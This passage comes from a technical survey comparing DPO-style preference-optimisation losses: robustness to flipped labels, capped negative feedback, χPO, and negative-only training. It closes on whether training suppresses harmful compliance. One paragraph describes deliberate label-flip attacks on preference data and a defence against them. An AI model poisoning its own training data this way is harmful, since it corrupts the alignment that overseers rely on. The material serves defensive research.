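|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.0007 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.089 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.009 |
| Unbiased correction, ε = 0.1 | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.063 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.027 | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0007 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.0007 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.00003 | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |

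Real margins are often much smaller than 5. At β = 0.1, a margin of −5 means that the chosen log-ratio is 50 below the rejected one, but Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run ended with an average gap of about 14, which is a margin of 1.4. For a mislabelled pair at −1.4, DPO's weight is 160% of its starting value, the sigmoid loss's is 63% and Hölder-DPO's is 40%. In a run like that, a redescending loss would reduce the influence of wrong labels but not eliminate it.

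The influence function describes a model that has already learned from clean data. At the first update, every margin is zero, so mislabelled pairs get the same weight as all the others. If the model memorises a wrong label early, the pair's margin becomes positive, and a redescending loss does nothing to undo the mistake.

### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Two older corrections assume that labels flip at random with a known probability ε. Both combine DPO's loss on the pair as labelled, L(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), with its loss on the reversed pair, L(−m).

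Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO, takes a weighted average:

(1 − ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)

The derivative of L(m) is −σ(−m) and that of L(−m) is σ(m). Since σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the weight is

β · [ (1 − ε) σ(−m) − ε σ(m) ] = β · [ σ(−m) − ε ]

With label smoothing, a pair's gradient weight reaches zero when its margin m is log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the assumed flip rate. At a flip rate of 10%, this is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Beyond that point, training narrows the margin again, so label smoothing limits the margin much as IPO's target does. This stops the model from becoming very confident in any label, right or wrong, but it only reduces the weight of a pair with a margin of −5 from 0.099 to 0.089.

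Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked instead for a loss whose average over the random flips equals DPO's loss on the true label. Call it U. It must satisfy

(1 − ε) · U(m) + ε · U(−m) = L(m)

and the same equation with m and −m exchanged. Solving the two equations gives

U(m) = [ (1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε), with weight β · [ σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) ]

At a 10% flip rate, the added term is 0.125, so the weight never falls below 0.125β, a fifth of its starting value. The loss also has no lower bound. As the margin grows, L(m) approaches zero and L(−m) approaches m, so the loss falls along the line −0.125m. The correction therefore brings back a problem of gradient ascent, that the updates never die away. At a 40% flip rate, the added term is 2, so the weight stays between 2β and 3β.

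The correction is right on average. If nine copies of a pair have the true label and one has the wrong label, the net push per copy is

0.9 · [ σ(−m) + 0.125 ] − 0.1 · [ σ(m) + 0.125 ] = σ(−m)

in units of β, exactly as with clean data. But a typical dataset contains each pair once, with one label. A flexible model can then lower the loss forever by widening every margin in the labelled direction, including the wrong ones. On a mislabelled pair, the correction pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO does, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge.

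The theorem covers policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features, up to normalisation. For these policies, when a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, the correction needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. This is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether the correction helps. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, a sentiment classifier scored the correction at 0.99 out of 1, DPO at 0.88, label smoothing at 0.83 and IPO at 0.82. Fujisawa and colleagues used the same set-up and found that Hölder-DPO, which reached 0.94 at 40% flips, beat the unbiased correction at every flip rate. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*,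 Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the correction did no better than DPO on two general datasets, even though it was given the true flip rate. The sentiment task may suit the correction unusually well, because the model only has to become more positive, so a loss that never stops pushing does little harm.

### Hölder-DPO

DPO's loss fits the model's preference probabilities, σ(m), to the labels by minimising a KL divergence. Fujisawa and colleagues replace this with a member of the Hölder family of divergences, which reacts less to outliers. The loss becomes

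L = −(1 + γ) σ(m)^γ + γ σ(m)^(1+γ)

and differentiating it gives the weight

β γ (1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)²

The factor σ(m)^γ removes the influence of pairs with very negative margins. At the default γ = 2, the weight is the same at m and −m, so a pair that the model ranks firmly against the label gets as little weight as one that it has already learned.

The guarantee is that the loss is redescending. Fujisawa and colleagues also claim that no earlier method has this property, which is too strong, because *ROPO* had already used the sigmoid loss as part of its own in 2024. They list Dr. DPO, another robust variant, as lacking the property too. Its loss is

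−β′ · log( average of σ(m)^(1/β′) )

Because the logarithm does not move the minimum, the loss with β′ = 1 is minimised at the same point as the sigmoid loss, and the influence of mislabelled pairs should return to zero. This holds when the average is over the whole dataset. In training, the average is over a small batch, and with a batch of one pair the loss is the same as DPO's.

To estimate the share of wrong labels, the method also assumes that a model trained on clean data would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. This assumption fails for near-ties, because if 60% of annotators prefer one answer, a good model still gives the reversed label a probability of 0.4. Fujisawa and colleagues removed pairs with similar scores from their sentiment experiment, which makes the assumption easier to meet.

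With s = σ(m) for each pair and γ = 2, the estimate simplifies to

share of wrong labels = 1 − mean(s²) · mean(s) / mean(s³)

This is exact if s is zero for every mislabelled pair and equal for all the others. But it measures how uneven the scores are, whatever the cause. If every label is correct and s is 0.9 for half of the pairs and 0.5 for the rest, the formula reports 13% wrong labels. (Anyone implementing the method should watch for two misprints. The general formula takes the smaller of zero and the estimate where it needs the larger, and a table of rival losses has a minus sign in label smoothing where there should be a plus.)

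Fujisawa and colleagues tested flip rates from 10% to 40%. On the sentiment task the estimate was accurate up to 20% and then fell behind, reaching only 24% when the true rate was 40%. Raising γ to 6 brought it to 41%, but the share of flagged pairs that really were mislabelled dropped from 93% to 83%. They also trained two larger models on multilingual conversations with 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 compared the answers with the dataset's preferred ones:

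| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| Unbiased correction | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1 | 64.7 |

The method estimated that about 25% of the original Anthropic-HH labels were wrong. When Fujisawa and colleagues read some of the flagged pairs, they often found a harmful request that both responses had answered. Such a pair may have no correct order, so some of the 25% may not be swapped labels. Removing the flagged pairs still improved every method they tested, and plain DPO trained on the cleaned data outperformed Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. The loss may therefore be more useful for finding bad pairs than for training the final model.

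### Symmetric losses and ROPO

Nishimori and colleagues start from a different property. A loss is symmetric if

L(m) + L(−m) = K

for some constant K. The sigmoid loss meets this condition with K = 1, and so does Hölder-DPO at γ = 2, with K = −1. If R is a model's average loss on clean labels, its average loss with random flips is

(1 − ε) R + ε (K − R) = (1 − 2ε) R + εK

With a symmetric loss, the expected loss on noisy labels rises and falls with the expected loss on clean labels, for any flip rate below one half. A model that is better than another on the clean labels is therefore also better on the noisy ones, and we can compare them without knowing the flip rate. Nishimori and colleagues conclude that minimising a symmetric loss preserves the true ranking of responses and improves on the reference model.

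The guarantee for symmetric losses assumes unlimited data and label flips that do not depend on the content of the pair. Under these conditions, DPO's loss would also preserve the ranking if the model could fit each pair freely, because random flips with probability below one half do not change which response wins more often. Symmetry helps more when the model is too limited to fit each pair freely.

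A symmetric loss can still perform poorly. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, is symmetric, but its weight is constant, so training keeps raising a pair's margin however large it already is. In a test where the model had to pick the larger of two handwritten digits, it was much less accurate than DPO's logistic loss on clean labels (77.7% against 89.8%) and only slightly more accurate with 40% of labels flipped (61.6% against 58.3%). The sigmoid loss scored 91.2% on clean labels and 68.8% with 40% flipped. The ramp loss, which falls in a straight line between margins of −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere, did slightly better than the sigmoid loss at every flip rate.

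ROPO mixes the sigmoid loss with DPO's:

L = 4α/(1 + α)² · [ −log σ(m) + α (1 − σ(m)) ]

With α = 14, the value Liang and colleagues used, the weight peaks near a margin of zero and falls to a quarter of that peak for very negative margins. Because the weight does not fall to zero, ROPO is not redescending. Liang and colleagues proved that when labels are flipped at random with probability below one half, the sigmoid part alone has the same optimum as on clean data. They kept some of DPO's loss because it gives less extreme preference probabilities and its stronger push may help when the labels are clean.

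Nishimori and colleagues compared the losses on Llama-3.2-3B with GPT-4o-mini as judge. These are win rates against reference answers, with and without flipped labels:

| Loss | Anthropic-HH, 0% | Anthropic-HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| Label smoothing | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Unbiased correction | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
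| ROPO's loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beat DPO at every flip rate tested, but more than half of its lead with 40% of labels flipped was already present with none flipped. The original labels may have been noisy enough to explain this, or the loss may help for another reason, such as the smaller weight it gives pairs at the start of training. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied the sampled answers, so they do not measure how much results vary between training runs.

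Liang and colleagues report far larger gains. For Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries with 40% of labels flipped, ROPO won 79.2% of comparisons with human-chosen summaries and DPO won 35.2%. The complete method does more than change the loss, though. It also drops the fifth of the pairs with the highest loss and replaces some of them with newly sampled responses. On Mistral-7B they tested the loss separately, using a chat benchmark of 805 questions:

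| Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

With 40% of the preference labels flipped, the loss alone scored 3.7 points higher than DPO, about twice the standard error of the difference. With no labels flipped, it scored 1.4 points lower, which could be chance, and the DPO score in that comparison comes from another team's published model.

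### Hard pairs that look mislabelled

A bounded loss depends only on the margin, so it cannot distinguish a mislabelled pair from a correct exception to the pattern in most of the data. Either kind of pair reaches a margin of −5 because training on other pairs lowers it. Suppose that most pairs favour detailed answers and a few prompts ask for a single word. As the model learns to write more, the margins of those few pairs fall. DPO then gives them more weight, which is how the model learns exceptions. At a margin of −5, the sigmoid loss gives them 150 times less weight than DPO does.

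A filter meant to remove mislabelled pairs can also remove pairs whose labels were not flipped. In one test of Liang and colleagues' filter, 60% of the dropped pairs had flipped labels and the other 40% had their original labels. When DPO's loss replaced ROPO's, only about 34% of the dropped pairs had flipped labels. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that DPO learned less from pairs whose responses had similar quality scores, but argues that such pairs are still informative and that discarding them can do harm.

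Bounded losses can also lose information about the strength of a preference. If 60% of annotators prefer one answer, DPO's margin settles at log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. The sigmoid loss has the same weight at margins m and −m, so the 60% always outweigh the 40%, and the margin keeps growing towards an optimum where the majority's answer has a preference probability of 1. Fujisawa and colleagues state that their method treats minority opinions as noise, and they advise against using it where disagreement is legitimate, as in forming opinions.

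Real labelling errors are rarely random. Nishimori and colleagues argue that their result also covers one-sided bias, such as an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. But in that extreme case, the labels contain no information about which of GPT-4's answers were worse, so no loss can recover it. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a milder bias by flipping labels so that shorter responses tended to win. Its method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose margins are easily disturbed. GAPO predicted the true preferences better than the noise-robust losses in the comparison.

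Deliberately flipped labels need another rule, because an attacker will choose the pairs that do the most damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) sets each pair's weight before training, giving less weight to pairs whose responses have feature vectors far apart. This avoids relying on the model's own margins, but it also reduces the influence of correctly labelled pairs whose responses clearly differ.

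Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, try to correct labels instead of reducing their influence. Their method uses the margin to classify each pair as correct, flipped or tied, and adjusts the direction and strength of the update accordingly. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. It is riskier than a bounded loss, because a correctly labelled but unusual pair mistaken for a flipped one would be trained in the wrong direction. Cho, Ahn and Yun checked whether the method merely reinforces its own early classifications and report that the classifications stayed stable.

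## What is given up when negative feedback is capped

DPO's loss is derived from the goal of achieving high reward with a small KL divergence from the reference model. A capped loss may no longer correspond to any goal of this kind. A cap can also waste the information that rejected responses contain about which plausible answers are wrong.

### Losses that still solve a reward problem

Pipano and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a more general one. Let t be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The penalty is

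D = Σ π_ref(y | x) · f(t)

summed over all possible responses, for some function f with f(1) = 0. KL is the case f(t) = t log t.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from response b to response a cannot improve the objective, so the reward gained must equal the penalty added. With R for the reward and f′ for the slope of f, this means

R(a) − R(b) = β f′(t_a) − β f′(t_b)

Putting the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry model gives a DPO-style loss in which f′(t) is the response's score. For KL the score is log t + 1, and the 1 cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's.

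The equation holds only if both responses have nonzero probability. If b's probability is already zero, it can't fall any further, so we can't tell from the policy how much worse b is. The substitution therefore works only if the best policy gives every response a nonzero probability, whatever the rewards. Pipano and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when the score f′(t) goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero (assuming that f′ has a limit there). The penalty is then infinitely steep at zero, so the best policy gives every response at least a tiny probability.

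The chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², fails this condition. Its score is t − 1, which cannot fall below −1. Suppose β is 0.1 and there are only two responses, each with a reference probability of one half. The largest possible score difference is then 0.1 · (2 − 0) = 0.2. For a reward gap of 0.2 or more, the best policy gives the worse response zero probability, so a gap of 0.2 and a gap of 5 lead to the same policy.

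### What this implies for a floor

The theorem concerns losses that score both responses with the same function. BDPO and MinorDPO set a lower bound on the rejected response's score only, so the theorem does not cover them directly. The following points are inferences from the formulas.

If BDPO used its floored score, log(λt + 1 − λ), for both responses, it would fail the condition, because that score cannot fall below log(1 − λ). Using the floor for only the rejected response makes the implied preferences inconsistent. If two responses have both fallen to a tenth of their reference probability, with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, BDPO's margin is −0.17 whichever one is labeled as chosen. The loss thus implies a 46% chance that each response beats the other, which no single set of rewards can produce.

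The floor also limits how strong a preference the loss can represent. In the running example, the chosen response starts at a probability of 0.4. Even if that rises to 1 and the rejected response's probability falls to 0, BDPO's margin reaches only 0.16, which corresponds to a 54% preference. DPO's margin can represent a preference of any strength, because the rejected log-ratio has no lower limit. The restriction matters mainly for short answers, because a chosen response of 200 tokens can gain so much log-probability that the floor on the rejected log-ratio hardly affects the result.

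Capping the loss gives up DPO's guarantee that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training finds the best trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference model. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, so losing the guarantee need not make the answers worse. BDPO scored slightly higher than DPO on benchmarks.

### Where the penalty has its minimum

DPO's loss depends only on responses in the data. Pipano and colleagues showed that the same loss can therefore also be derived from a second optimization problem, in which the penalty for departing from the reference model covers only those responses, so the model can shift probability to any other response without being penalized.

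Pipano and colleagues assume that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it. They call this assumption mild because the data usually contain only two responses per prompt. Under this assumption, moving probability from a response in the data to the unseen one does not lower the reward, and it reduces the penalty while f is still falling. If f has its minimum at t = c, with c no greater than 1, every response in the data, including the chosen one, ends at or below c times its reference probability.

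For KL, f(t) = t log t has its minimum at 1/e, about 0.37, so both responses lose at least 63% of their probability. Pipano and colleagues conclude that f should have its minimum at 1 or above, and call such functions displacement-resistant.

The condition explains the direction of likelihood displacement better than its size. A fall to 37% is a drop of 1 in log-probability, or about 0.5% per token over 200 tokens, but Mouiche and Bahi measured an average drop of almost 12 in one DPO run. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is necessary but not proven sufficient, and that it describes optimal policies, not the course of training. When the minimum is exactly at 1, the chosen response still cannot end above its reference probability under the theorem, but it need not end below it.

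### SquaredPO: a score that falls faster

The loss that Pipano and colleagues built from these two conditions does the opposite of putting in a floor. SquaredPO uses f(t) = ½(log t)², which has its minimum at 1. Its score is

f′(t) = log t / t

This score falls much faster than DPO's log t. The margin of a pair therefore becomes large after a small drop in the rejected response's probability, and the shared coefficient, β σ(−m), shrinks sooner. Differentiating the score gives

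rejected weight = β σ(−m) · (1 − log r) / r

and the chosen weight is the same with r_w in place of r. The next table shows both weights for β = 0.1 when the chosen response stays at its reference probability:

| r | DPO's score | DPO's weight on both responses | SquaredPO's score | SquaredPO's chosen weight | SquaredPO's rejected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
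| 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.048 | −1.4 | 0.047 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | 0.044 | −23 | 0.009 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | −3.0 | 0.043 | −60 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 0.039 | −461 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

SquaredPO first pushes the rejected response down several times harder than DPO, then almost stops. A loss can thus limit the total push on a rejected response without a floor, by ending training on the pair early. But the chosen response loses its learning signal at the same time, whereas under BDPO it keeps nearly all of it.

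If the chosen response loses probability while the pair is still active, its weight grows, which counteracts displacement. But the weight becomes negative once the response is more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as under the reference model. A 200-token response reaches that point with an average gain of only 0.5% per token. SquaredPO therefore keeps the chosen response's probability close to its starting value.

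Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries from the TL;DR dataset, with β at 0.01. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries by the untrained model on 512 held-out posts. These are the win rates, with chi-squared preference optimization, another DPO variant, as a further baseline:

| Epochs | SquaredPO | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
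| 2 | 50.6 | 48.9 | 45.0 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 48.3 | 34.7 |

After one epoch, the three methods were practically tied on summarization and on two chat benchmarks. After four epochs, DPO's summaries had become much worse than the untrained model's. SquaredPO avoided this decline, but its win rate never rose clearly above 50%. The experiment shows that SquaredPO does little harm in long training, but it remains unclear whether the method teaches the model much.

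The choice of β also favours SquaredPO. At β = 0.01, DPO's coefficient halves only when the rejected log-ratio has fallen by 110, or about 42% per token over 200 tokens. SquaredPO's halves after a fall of 3.5, or 1.7% per token. DPO was therefore pushing at nearly full strength throughout, and a higher β might have prevented part of its decline. (Pipano and colleagues point out that they tuned nothing for SquaredPO, so its own best setting may be elsewhere too.)

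Of the chosen responses that had lost probability after the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. On a small Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.57% and 1.64%. These percentages count unbroken declines, so they don't show how many responses ended below their reference probability. On average, chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO.

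### Chi-squared preference optimization

A penalty can also protect against answers that the data say nothing about. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, studied overoptimization, in which a model's answers get worse while its reward, as estimated from limited data, keeps rising. They argue that KL is too weak to prevent this. Their replacement, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), uses the score

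φ(t) = t + log t

The t comes from the chi-squared divergence and the logarithm from the KL divergence. Huang and colleagues added the logarithm to meet the condition that the chi-squared divergence alone fails.

The guarantee stays the same for the score t + γ log t with any γ greater than 0 and at most 1, so the logarithmic term can be very small. With γ = 0.01, when a response becomes a million times less likely, its score falls by only 1.14, compared with 13.8 in DPO. Requiring the score to go to minus infinity therefore rules out a strict floor, but it allows scores that behave almost like one at any probability that training reaches.

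The weights in χPO are β σ(−m)(1 + r_w) for the chosen response and β σ(−m)(1 + r) for the rejected one. If the chosen response's probability doesn't change, the rejected weight starts equal to the chosen weight and falls toward half of it as the rejected response becomes less likely. This limit is mild, and if both responses become very unlikely, the weights are again equal, as in DPO. χPO restricts responses that gain probability more strongly, because their score rises in proportion to t instead of its logarithm. If all rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the best policy under χPO makes a response at most about 1 + R_max/β times as likely as before. Under KL, the limit is exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are about 11 and 22,000.

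The loss also clips the margin to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max. A pair outside this range has no gradient, so the loss stops pushing apart responses that are already well separated. It also stops correcting pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, much as a redescending loss does. Huang and colleagues chose the limits so that they never exclude the best policy.

### What the guarantee requires

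The guarantee compares the trained model with any other policy π*. With high probability, the shortfall in average reward is at most

constant · √(C/n), where C is the average of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over π*'s own responses

and n is the number of pairs. The number C measures how well the reference model's responses cover those of π*. A policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of one half has C = 2. If the reference probability is one in a thousand, C is 1,000, and the same guarantee needs 500 times as many pairs.

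For long answers, C is extremely large if a policy always produces one exact wording. The guarantee is useful for policies that spread probability over many wordings, as the reference model does. For example, a policy that samples eight answers from the reference model and keeps the best has a C of at most 8.

DPO's corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, even when a good, well-covered policy exists. Huang and colleagues proved that adding a supervised term to DPO does not generally fix this. Their own theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference model generated both responses, and that the model can represent the best policy. The theorem's constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance.

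Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses and two candidate reward functions. Both functions fit the data equally well if neither of two rare responses appears there, which happens in about 12% of datasets with ten pairs. Training may then settle on the wrong function. Their formulas give these probabilities at β = 0.1:

| Response | In the data | True reward | Reward learned | Reference | DPO | χPO |
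|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Poor | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| Best | no | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| Bad | no | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

The average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03 under DPO and rises to 0.36 under χPO. Under DPO, both responses in the data lose probability to a bad response that no annotator has seen. χPO also gives this response too much probability, but far less than DPO does. χPO does better because it limits how much any response can gain. A floor on the rejected score does not set such a limit.

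An experiment on TL;DR summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model agrees with the theory about robustness. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline:

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the error of about 2 points. χPO also adds a second penalty at the same β, which keeps the model closer to the reference, so DPO would get some of the same advantage from a higher β. The experiment is evidence that χPO protects against training too long or with too low a β, but not that its best model is better than DPO's.

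### Training on wrong answers alone

Capping negative feedback protects against overoptimization, but that protection is worth less if rejected responses carry most of the information. An early comparison by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, suggested that they carry a good deal. The researchers tested many training methods on small artificial problems and on full-size language models. Methods that sampled from the model during training, or that pushed down the likelihood of some responses, generally did better than methods that only imitated good responses from a fixed dataset. They describe the better methods as mode-seeking, meaning that the methods concentrate probability on some of the good responses instead of covering all of them.

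Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went further and removed the positive examples. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH with eight fresh answers per problem. One version of the training learned only from correct answers and another only from wrong ones. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct:

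| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 8 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, correct ones weighted by 0.1 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

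Training on wrong answers alone produced almost all of the gain at k = 1. It also preserved the model's range of solutions, whereas training on correct answers alone lowered the MATH score at k = 256 by 5.7 points. On MATH at k = 256, the model trained on wrong answers alone matched the untrained model, so the training did not extend that range. The larger gains on AIME at k = 256 amount to only two or three problems.

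The range survives because a newly sampled wrong answer consists mostly of likely tokens, and when training pushes these down, their probability spreads over the alternatives. Pushing down unlikely tokens would cause the squeezing effect.

These results do not justify an unlimited push. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the push on a wrong token's logit is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the token's probability, so it fades as the token becomes unlikely. Fresh sampling has a similar effect on average, and TOPR's weight imitates that effect for stale data. The method therefore combines strong negative training with a built-in cap, and the fading starts from the model's current behaviour.

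The results do give a reason to avoid caps that take effect too early. Once BDPO's gate has closed, training resembles imitation of the chosen response, and imitating correct answers reduced pass@k here. Cho and colleagues measured accuracy but not pass@k, so we don't know whether BDPO also reduces pass@k.

Negative-only training also needs a model that can already solve the problems. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. Training on wrong answers alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the original model reaches with reasoning on. Training on correct answers alone did not improve the model. Negative-only training thus seems to have uncovered an existing ability. Both models are from the Qwen family, and Zhu and colleagues recommend the method for models with strong prior knowledge.

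### Which rejected responses are worth the push

How much a cap gives up depends on how much the model can learn from the rejected responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* provides evidence that they matter little. Varying the quality of the rejected responses while keeping the chosen ones fixed hardly changed DPO's performance, whereas improving the chosen responses while keeping the rejected ones fixed consistently raised it.

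The paper supports this with a formula for the policy that minimises DPO's loss. Let π_w and π_l be the distributions from which the chosen and rejected responses come. If the two are independent,

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

Two sets of rejected responses that differ only where π_w is small can lead to similar policies. But rejected responses can still matter under the formula. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so halving π_l for a response that annotators sometimes choose multiplies that response's weight by about 1,000.

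Other studies find that negative examples matter a great deal. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used multiple-choice questions and a model that scores answers by a ratio of likelihoods. During a critical phase of training, each negative example improved accuracy much more than a positive example did in supervised fine-tuning. Plausible wrong answers had the most influence, and training on correct answers alone barely lowered their likelihood. A method that stops using rejected responses early might therefore leave these errors in place. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this finding by training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning.

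Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about near misses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on a stronger model's answers, then ran DPO with the stronger model's answers as the chosen responses. They varied only the source of the rejected responses, all of which were verifiably wrong. On programming problems, using smaller models' wrong answers produced better results than using the trained model's own wrong answers in all 18 combinations tested. The same pattern appeared in mathematics.

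For the 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate on 5,000 held-out problems rose from 59.73% to 63.28% as the share of rejected responses that came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went from 0 to 100%. Sampling error on a test of this size is below 1 point, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

Cai and colleagues explain the result by the overlap between responses. If the task is to return the largest item in a list, a program that returns the smallest gets the essential step wrong. A near miss, such as a program that returns the largest item but never less than zero, shares that step with the correct program and differs only in a detail. Training against the near miss therefore also trains against much of the correct program. The same overlap causes gradient entanglement, and it would make near misses less effective as rejected responses in DPO. Hamdan and Yuret's test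 requires a model to choose among given answers rather than write one, so near misses could help there and still harm text generation.

The rejected responses still had to be about the task. Cai and colleagues reassigned them to the wrong prompts and shuffled their code tokens, and both versions worked better than gibberish of the same length. Gibberish added little to further training on the chosen responses. Within a fixed set of candidates, those less likely under the reference model did slightly better than those more likely (63.14% against 61.88% for one source).

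This last finding suggests a drawback of gates, though Cai and colleagues did not test for it. Gate-DPO weakens the push on unlikely responses, which could include the rejected responses that were most useful here. BDPO's floor would not target those responses specifically.

A response with a wrong final answer can also contain a lot of correct reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate 19,000 reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers. The resulting model far outperformed the standard instruction-tuned version and was only 5 to 10% behind a model trained on the same number of correct traces. For long reasoning, a cap on negative feedback may therefore discard less useful signal than it protects, particularly if the cap applies to individual tokens.

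### Behaviour that must be suppressed

Reducing the probability of a bad response from one in a thousand to one in a million hardly matters for ordinary answers, but it does for dangerous ones. If a model complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. If it complies once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.1%.

A cap can stop the rejected term from pushing down a response's probability before it is low enough. Once a harmful one-word answer has fallen from a probability of 0.1 to 0.001, BDPO's rejected term hardly pushes it down any further, and MinorDPO's does not push it down at all. The answer may still become less likely if the refusal gains probability at its expense, as happened to the rejected responses in BDPO's toy task, but the rejected term does not ensure this. The same drawback appeared in a trained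 language model, where Gate-DPO's margins were about two fifths smaller than DPO's in one comparison.

For long answers, the probability of one exact text is a poor measure of the danger, because a model can phrase a harmful answer in many ways. Training has to lower the total probability of all of them, and its success depends on how much lowering the probability of one text also lowers the probability of similar texts. A gate that closes after a 2% drop in each token's probability leaves little time for this, so a tight cap on the whole response is poorly suited to harmful examples.

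Uncapped negative feedback is not a safe alternative, because it makes a rejected response less likely without controlling which responses become more likely. Even a very large drop in the probability of one harmful answer is no improvement if another harmful answer takes its place. In Huang and colleagues' example, the probability went to a bad response that was missing from the data. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, DPO training meant to increase refusals reduced them.

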